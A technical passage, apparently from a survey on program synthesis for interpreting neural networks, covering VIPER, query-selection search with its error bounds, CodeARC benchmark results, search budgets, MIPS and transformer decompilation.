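Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to program search. They trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that imitates it, in a DSL of simple feedback controllers and conditions for switching between them. In each round of their method, neurally directed program search, the current program drives a lap and the network is run on the sensor readings from that lap. The search then looks for a similar program whose outputs are closer to the network's on all the readings so far. When they left out the program's own laps,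 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete the race. With those laps, the search found one that lapped the easier track in 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 for the network.

The search continues only while the program's reward improves, so it produces programs that drive well rather than programs that closely copy the network. On the easier track, the program's steering varied far less than the network's. The programs also completed four new tracks on which the networks crashed, which makes them better drivers there but wrong as explanations of the networks.

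The slower driving may account for much of this difference. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a reward that gave less credit for speed. Of the networks that learned to complete their training track, between 69% and 100% also completed each new track.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a similar loop to extract decision trees. Their method, VIPER, gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action is costly. The weight of a situation s is

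V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a and letting the network act from then on, V(s) is the total if the network also chooses the first action, and the minimum is over all actions. In the video game Pong, the weight should be small while the ball is far away, since the network can make up for a wrong move, and large just before the ball reaches the paddle.

On Atari Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score, whereas DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Even the smaller tree is too large for most people to read, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that the extracted tree performs poorly if the network isn't close to some tree.

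VIPER's weights favour earning reward over agreeing with the network, and a policy can do well at one and badly at the other. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy matches the expert on all but one step and earns nothing, while another differs from the expert on all but one step and earns almost the maximum. Someone who wants to predict the network's actions should therefore leave out the weights.

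The situations a program reaches also depend on where its runs start. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that the tree could lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't have this fault, so the test runs had missed a difference between the network and the tree.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

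A program can't drift if its answers don't affect the next input, as with the strings in the invented example. The search can still use its candidates to choose inputs, by looking for ones on which they disagree. Chan and Cotterell do this with programs from a language model:

1. Draw a fixed sample of inputs. In their experiments, a language model generates 64 inputs that resemble the known examples.
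2. Have a language model write programs to fit the known examples, again 64 in the experiments.
3. Give zero weight to programs that contradict a known example, and equal weights to the rest.
4. Run the programs on the sample and group those that give the same outputs on all of it. A group's weight is its share of the total.
5. For each input in the sample, calculate how much information the answer would provide on average. Run the target on the best input.
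6. Remove the programs that gave a different answer and rescale the other weights. If too few programs remain, have the language model write new ones with all the examples so far in the prompt.
7. Stop when one group holds more than half of the weight, and return any program from it. Otherwise, go back to step 5.

Step 4 groups programs that give the same outputs on the sampled inputs. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, also grouped programs this way, and Chaudhuri explains that it kept one program from each group.

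The new programs in step 6 come from a longer prompt, which makes programs that fit the added examples more likely. To avoid counting those examples twice, the method weights each program by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the new one.

All the programs in a group predict the same answer to each input, so the information from an input depends only on how the weight divides between the possible answers:

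information = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the total weight of the groups that predict answer y. For a yes-or-no question, an even split gives 1 bit, which is the maximum. If every group predicts the same answer, the input gives 0 bits.

Suppose the language model's programs for the invented network fall into three groups: those that accept strings with an even number of a's (weight 0.4), those that accept strings of even length (weight 0.4), and those that accept strings with no a's (weight 0.2).

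| String | Even number of a's (0.4) | Even length (0.4) | No a's (0.2) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | reject | accept | reject | 0.97 bits |
| b | accept | reject | accept | 0.97 bits |
| aa | accept | accept | reject | 0.72 bits |
| bb | accept | accept | accept | 0 bits |

The search picks "ab" or "b". If it picks "b", the network accepts it, which eliminates the even-length rule. The even-number rule now has 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of the weight, so the search stops and returns it. Starting with "aa" would have eliminated only the third group and left the other two with equal weight.

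When the search stops after "b", the "no a's" rule still has a third of the weight. Trying "aa" as well would have eliminated it, so the threshold of one half saves a query but leaves the result less certain.

### Limits on the number of queries and the error

Chan and Cotterell prove that the search can't take very long if every query is informative. Let p be the starting weight of the true group, and suppose that even the most likely answer to each query provides at least γ bits. For "b", the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6, so γ is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74. The number of queries is then at most

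⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This holds because each answer multiplies the true group's weight by at least 2^γ, so the weight soon passes one half. In the example, the limit is one query. If p were 1 in 1,000 and γ were 0.7, it would be 13.

The bound requires that the target be deterministic, that p be above zero and no more than one half, and that the starting weights have finite entropy (a finite average information content). The weights must also be exact, whereas the experiments estimate them from 64 programs.

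Even then, the search may stop at the wrong group. This happens exactly when some other group fits every answer and started with more weight than the true one.

A second bound covers inputs outside the sample. If the search draws N inputs independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every program f in the true group satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

where error(f) is the share of all inputs, drawn in the same way, on which f differs from the target, and p(f) is the program's own starting probability. With N = 64 and δ = 0.05, a program with a starting probability of 0.4 has an error of at most 6.1%. For a program with a probability of one in a million, the limit is 26%. The term with p(f) allows for the chance that one of many programs fits by luck, like the number of possible diagrams in the bound that Torfah and colleagues used.

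A larger sample tightens this bound, but it can also increase the number of queries because it splits the programs into more groups. A small sample can group together programs that the search should separate. Suppose the invented network accepts "aaabbb", and two candidates remain. One treats this string as a single exception, and the other accepts every string with three a's and three b's. They differ only on the other 19 such strings. A random sample of 64 strings misses all 19 about 55% of the time, and then no query from the sample can separate the candidates. If the sample includes one of the 19 and the candidates have equal weights, querying that string gives one bit of information, whereas querying a string outside the 19 gives none.

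The error bound applies only if the search has found the true group. The search doesn't check this directly, because it runs the target only on the inputs it queries. Limiting the queries saves effort when a person has to supply each answer, but a trained network can often label all 64 inputs with little compute. The search could then compare the returned program with every label.

### Results on CodeARC

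Chan and Cotterell tested the method on the Python functions in CodeARC, so none of the targets was a trained network. They compared it with CodeARC's standard procedure, in which the language model chooses its own inputs and can request two counterexample checks. Their own method had no such checks. In the table, the arrows go from the standard procedure to the new method, and the number of examples includes the starting ones:

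| Model | Solved, 1 starting example | Examples used | Solved, 10 starting examples | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% → 16.6% | 19.0 → 15.8 | 12.5% → 17.6% | 27.6 → 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% → 21.2% | 16.6 → 12.9 | 14.2% → 27.3% | 26.9 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% → 22.9% | 19.5 → 9.0 | 15.6% → 32.2% | 27.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% → 33.4% | 11.1 → 10.8 | 29.9% → 41.5% | 18.8 → 19.7 |
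| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% → 24.0% | 13.3 → 5.9 | 11.3% → 33.2% | 21.4 → 19.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% → 17.0% | 16.2 → 13.5 | 26.4% → 22.6% | 22.9 → 23.7 |

The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, for Olmo 3 7B with ten starting examples. The largest reduction in examples used was 10.5, for Qwen2.5 7B with one starting example. Ministral 8B solved fewer functions with the new method in both settings. With ten starting examples, it also used slightly more examples, as did Qwen2.5 32B.

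Runs that started with one example and returned a program used 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, so most stopped after one or two queries. The table's averages are much higher, apparently because runs that returned no program count as using the full budget of 30 examples.

Part of the gain comes from sampling more programs. The new method sampled about 110 per function, while the standard procedure submitted fewer than three on average. As a control, Chan and Cotterell sampled 112 programs, kept those that fit the single starting example and returned one from the largest group, without any queries. In this comparison, the control solved 16.0% of the functions for Olmo 3 7B, the standard procedure 6.3% and the full method 24.3%. More than half of that model's gain therefore required no queries. The full method did significantly better than the control for all six models except Llama 3.2 3B.

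The rule for choosing inputs had little effect on accuracy. When the search picked inputs at random from the sample, its accuracy was within two percentage points of its accuracy with the information rule for every model. The search needed 0.3 to 1.2 fewer examples per run with the information rule. In another control, the search gave every consistent program the same weight, even after resampling. It then needed 1.0 to 2.5 more examples, and its accuracy did not change significantly.

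The programs the language model proposed mattered more. With one starting example, 13% to 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fit all the answers. Another 34% to 63% stopped on a wrong program.

Chan and Cotterell attribute many of these wrong results to the overconfidence noted in the last section. The language model gives its largest group too much weight, and the search ends once any group has more than half of the weight. Sampling more programs improved accuracy, which was still rising at 256 programs, the largest number they tried.

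### When the rule is missing or the network is irregular

Suppose the language model never proposes the even-number rule for the invented network. The other two groups then start with two thirds and one third of the weight, so the search returns "even length" without querying the network. That rule agrees with the network on only about half of the strings. The weights only compare the candidates with each other, so a high weight isn't evidence that a program matches the network.

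A missing rule also affects which inputs the search tries. If every candidate for the email network requires an @ sign, they all reject "25.net". According to the formula, that input provides no information, so the search never runs the network on it and never discovers that the network accepts it. The search therefore also needs random tests, or a checker like that of Weiss and colleagues, which can find behaviour that no candidate predicts.

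When a network is irregular, a single unusual answer can eliminate the best program. Suppose "b" is one of the 20 exceptions, so the network rejects it. The search then removes the even-number rule and "no a's", leaving all the weight on "even length". A language model that samples its answers can cause the same error on any input. Chan and Cotterell assume a deterministic target and leave noisy ones to future work.

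One remedy is to reduce the weight of contradicted programs instead of removing them. The invented network follows its rule on about 99% of strings, so the search could multiply a program's weight by 0.99 if it predicts the network's answer and by 0.01 if it doesn't. After the misleading answer to "b", "even length" would have 98.5% of the weight. If the search then tried "ab", the network would reject it, as the even-number rule predicts, and the weights would return to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But the search would have stopped after "b" if its threshold were one half. A search that tolerates exceptions therefore needs a much higher threshold, and more queries to reach it.

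## Where the search budget runs out

A search that tolerates exceptions needs extra queries. It can reach its limit on queries, candidate programs, counterexample checks or calls to a language model. Doubling one of these budgets may help a lot or not at all, depending on why the search is failing.

### Candidate programs

In the example DSL, the number of well-typed programs grows about 40-fold for every two symbols. At a million programs a second, enumeration takes about 50 minutes for size 13, 33 hours for size 15 and 56 days for size 17. Doubling the budget five times is therefore not enough to reach programs two symbols longer.

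Adding processors helps only a little with growth like this. Fijalkow and colleagues split a probabilistic grammar into parts with roughly equal total probability and gave each processor one part, so that no two processors tried the same program. With six processors instead of two, Heap Search produced 7.6 times as many programs in the same time. The gain exceeded the threefold increase in processors partly because the smaller grammars were quicker to enumerate. In the example DSL, 7.6 times as many programs would extend the search to programs about one symbol longer.

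Searching programs in a better order can help more than a larger budget. HySynth, described earlier, counts how often each building block appears in a language model's programs but ignores where it appears. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) keeps those programs as trees and favours a building block where the surrounding code matches the trees. On ARC puzzles, its search solved 40% of the tasks, while the language model's own programs solved 13%. The paper's description of the setup gives a lower figure for the model's programs, at most 7%, but the gap is large either way. The search didn't call the language model again after the initial samples.

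### Network queries

Doubling the number of random tests halves the smallest error they can rule out. In the invented example, 306 tests can rule out an error of about 1%, and 612 can rule out one of 0.5%.

Finding every exception takes many more runs of the network. With uniform draws, the search needs about 1,400 runs on average to find ten of the 20 exceptions and about 7,400 to find all of them. Testing each of the 2,047 strings once would find them all in fewer runs, but this soon becomes impractical too, because each letter added to the maximum length doubles the number of runs.

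Wei and colleagues measured the value of extra queries on CodeARC, whose targets are hidden Python functions and not networks. They changed the total number of input-output examples a model could see, and averaged the success rates over the versions with and without function names:

| Examples allowed | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 49.6% | 53.8% |
| 30 | 50.5% | 56.1% |

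Every task starts with ten examples, so the first row shows how the models did without any queries. Allowing twenty queries added 6.8 percentage points for o1-mini and 4.8 for o3-mini. Nearly all of o1-mini's gain came from the first ten queries. The second ten added 0.9 points, or about 20 of 2,228 tasks, which could be chance. The limit often made no difference to o3-mini, which used about 16 of its 30 examples on average.

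Extra examples also help some methods more than others. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) tested language models on 100 functions with increasing numbers of examples. Models that went straight to writing code improved only moderately. A method that first wrote possible rules in ordinary language and then turned them into code found more functions and kept improving, but it required a lot of computation.

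### Counterexample checks

Counterexamples improve the program much less once the search has found the main rule. In the invented example, the first four counterexamples led the search from a program that accepts every string to the even-number rule, raising agreement from about 50% to 99.0%. In a language that allows special cases, each later counterexample corrects one string, which raises agreement by only 0.05 percentage points. Later counterexamples are also harder to find, since random testing needs about 100 runs on average to find one when 20 exceptions remain, but 2,047 when only one remains.

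CodeARC's functions have no such exceptions to a simpler rule built in, but a model can still be far from the right program when it asks for its first check. Wei and colleagues varied the number of checks for four models, and all four did better with more, perhaps because they had more chances to find and fix errors. Only 38.9% of o3-mini's first programs passed differential testing, but its final success rate with two checks was 56.1%. If both figures come from the same runs, o3-mini solved another 17% of the tasks by revising its program after a single counterexample.

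CodeARC counts a task as solved as soon as any program passes, so each extra check also gives an extra attempt. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the information in a counterexample from the effect of another try.

A language model can also look for the counterexamples, but each check then uses model calls. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) compared ways of using these calls to find an input on which two programs give different outputs. A search that branched widely at first and less at each later step reached a 90% chance of success with about a quarter of the calls that a full search tree needed.

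### Samples from a language model

Suppose each program that a language model writes has a probability p of being good enough, independently of the others. The chance of at least one good program among k samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a good program per sample, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 2,000 have an 86% chance. Doubling the samples doesn't help if the model has no chance of writing a good program.

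More samples also make it more likely that a bad program gets a good score by luck. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method that draws k programs and keeps the one with the lowest error on m held-out examples. The uncertainty from choosing among them grows roughly in proportion to

√(ln(k/δ) / m),

where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading result. With δ = 0.05, going from 1,000 to 2,000 samples requires only about 7% more held-out examples to keep the uncertainty the same. Checking extra programs is therefore cheap, and the main question is whether the model can write a good one at all. In the paper's experiments, the method succeeded with 200 examples on algorithmic tasks that language models failed to learn by training on 100,000.

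*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of using 64 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 to write control programs for mobile networks, with ten runs of each. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. Searches that drew 16 programs and then made 12 rounds of four changes kept improving. The score measured how well a program did its job, so the result may not carry over to finding programs that match a trained neural network.

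Even heavy sampling fails if the hidden program has many steps that depend on each other. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recover a sequence of text replacements from examples. The order of the replacements often matters. For example, replacing a with b and then b with c turns "a" into "c", but the opposite order turns it into "b". The harder set has 1,216 tasks, each with 2 to 20 replacements and 50 examples. Even if the model knew which letters a step replaces, it would still have to choose among 143,364 possible strings of one to three letters to put in their place. Recent models, including GPT-5, solved fewer than 5% of the tasks with long sequences, even when the search was scaled up to use a lot of compute.

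### Four failures that look alike

Suppose the budget is gone and the best program still disagrees with the network too often. There are four possible reasons:

- A wrong program fits every input tried, so the search has no reason to continue.
- The language can't express the rule.
- The language can express the rule, but the program is too large for the search to reach.
- No compact program exists.

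Testing on new inputs exposes a wrong program that fits by luck, because it agrees with the network much less often on them than on the inputs used in the search. In the invented example, `not (count_a = 1)` fits the first four strings perfectly but agrees with the network on only about 53% of new ones. The o3-mini programs that fit all ten examples but failed differential testing had the same problem. The remedy is to label more inputs, since enumerating more programs doesn't help while the search accepts a wrong one.

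We can test the language by looking for two inputs that give different outputs in the network but must give the same output in every program the language can express. In the example DSL, "aab" and "aba" are such a pair if only one of them is an exception. When the exceptions are scattered, counting all such conflicts gives the 99.0% ceiling from earlier. No search budget can raise that ceiling, but adding a building block that depends on the order of the letters might. This test is no use for Python, which can express any finite list of exceptions.

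To test whether a program is too large for the search to reach, the researcher can write several programs of the suspected size, hide them and run the same search on them. If the search misses these as well, its failure on the network is only weak evidence that no program exists. In the version of the example where the exceptions are the strings with three a's and three b's, the ceiling is 100%, so the language isn't the obstacle. But a search limited to one day would also miss most hidden programs of 17 symbols, so it needs a larger budget, a new building block or a smaller target.

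Showing that no compact program exists is the hardest task, because a completed enumeration rules out only the sizes it has covered. Counting helps in the invented example, where there are about 6 × 10^47 ways to choose 20 exceptions from 2,047 strings but only about 5 × 10^12 well-typed programs of size 17. Even in a language that reads the order of the letters, short programs could describe only a tiny share of these sets, so nearly all of them have no program much shorter than a list of their members.

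With a real network, the evidence is indirect. If the search recovers hidden programs of a given size but finds none for the network, the network is less likely to have one. Another warning sign is that each addition to the program corrects only the specific inputs it lists and doesn't improve agreement on new inputs. It then makes sense to stop searching and report the short rule with its known exceptions.

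### Splitting the target

A search that is too expensive for the whole target may be cheap for its parts. In the three-a's-and-three-b's version of the example, enumeration finds the even-number rule at size 5. The researcher can then set a new target, the strings on which the network breaks that rule. This program describes them exactly:

(count_a = count_b) and (count_a = 1 + 2)

The program that the second search has to find has size 9. There are about 2.2 million well-typed programs of up to that size, so the second search takes about two seconds, while the search for the combined program took 56 days. The second search should score programs by IoU instead of agreement, as with the rarely active neurons earlier.

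Two studies described earlier also used smaller targets. Eberhardinger and colleagues cut recordings of game-playing agents into short stretches. Hayes and colleagues wrote programs for one attention head at a time, at a cost of about nine cents per head.

### Turning internal states into variables

A search can also divide the computation itself by reading the network's internal states. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this with a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which can be written as two functions:

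new state = f(old state, input)

output = g(new state)

MIPS trains a small network for a task, simplifies its weights and records the states it passes through. If the states form tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers. It can then write f and g as tables and search for a short formula for each. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. The resulting program used the usual method of adding digit by digit.

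One bit would be enough for a network that follows the even-number rule. The formula for f flips the bit at every a, and the formula for g checks it. MIPS solved the closest task in its benchmark, which is to report after each input bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. That comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models.

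Michaud and colleagues identify two main kinds of network on which MIPS failed. In the first kind, noise or non-linear behaviour blurred the states, so a few table entries were wrong and no simple formula fit the tables. This happened with a network that subtracts one absolute value from another. The second kind, which includes the networks that report the most frequent number so far, stored information in continuous values that don't form clusters.

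MIPS can also face too many candidates to search. It labels clusters with strings of bits by trying every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments with two bits and 40,320 with three, but about 2 × 10^13 with four. This may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits but not the last four.

The 52% figure also comes from favourable networks. Michaud and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could do each task and dropped any task on which training didn't reach 100% accuracy, so they would have excluded a network with 20 exceptions.

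### Decompiling small transformers

The method of Huang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, starts from a complete program and makes it smaller. It first translates the network into D-RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the attention layers. Attention becomes two operations, one that selects positions and one that averages their contents. The method then removes parts that have little effect on the output and tries to replace the rest with simple operations from a library.

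One four-layer transformer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, translates into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left three lines, which count the characters and choose the most common. A one-layer transformer trained for the same task translates into only 56 lines, and pruning those gave an equivalent program. The pruning works on groups of lines first, so it never has to write out the full program.

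Huang and colleagues obtained programs for 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 9 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. On the other three tasks and three of the other languages, no transformer had learned to handle inputs much longer than those in training. The transformers for the remaining five languages did handle longer inputs, but their behaviour changed too much when the researchers replaced the normalisation steps with linear ones. Short programs that the method can't find may exist for these five languages.

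One of the failed tasks was deciding whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s, essentially the rule in the invented example. The best transformer was right on 93.9% of short inputs but only 63.2% of the longest ones, where guessing would give about 50%. MIPS found a program for almost the same task because its recurrent network had learned the rule perfectly. Whether a compact program exists can therefore depend on the network as well as the task.

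The team also measured these success rates on selected networks, keeping the transformer that handled long inputs best for each task. They then trained ten more transformers with different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, and could decompile 56 of the 80. They could decompile all ten for finding the most frequent character, but only one of the ten for counting from one number to another.

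Restricting the inputs sometimes helps. Six transformers were almost perfect on the lengths used in training but failed on much longer inputs. When programs had to match them only on the training lengths, three of the six could be decompiled. The resulting programs don't match the transformers on longer inputs, so they can't explain why the transformers fail there.

### Putting the parts together

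Each way of splitting the target leaves some work for later. In the invented example, combining the two programs is easy. The 20 exceptions all have an odd number of a's, so the network accepts a string if either program returns true.

The programs for short stretches of a game are harder to combine, because nothing in them determines which one applies next. Explaining the whole agent would also require a rule for choosing a program based on what the agent sees, and that rule might be as hard to find as the original program.

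Each program for an attention head has a fixed place in the network, but it describes only where the head gets its information, not what the head does with it. Small errors can also add up. If each of GPT-2's 144 heads had a program that was right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, all of them would be right at once only 24% of the time. Many of these errors might not affect the output, so the only way to know whether they matter is to run the combined program and compare it with the whole network on fresh inputs.

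MIPS avoids most of this work because a recurrent network repeats the same step, so the two formulas fit into a ready-made loop. Huang and colleagues avoid it by keeping the parts connected from the start and checking each simplification against the whole transformer's output. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple program of this kind, though it may contain short programs for individual tasks. Someone who found them would still have to work out when the model uses each one and how they affect each other.
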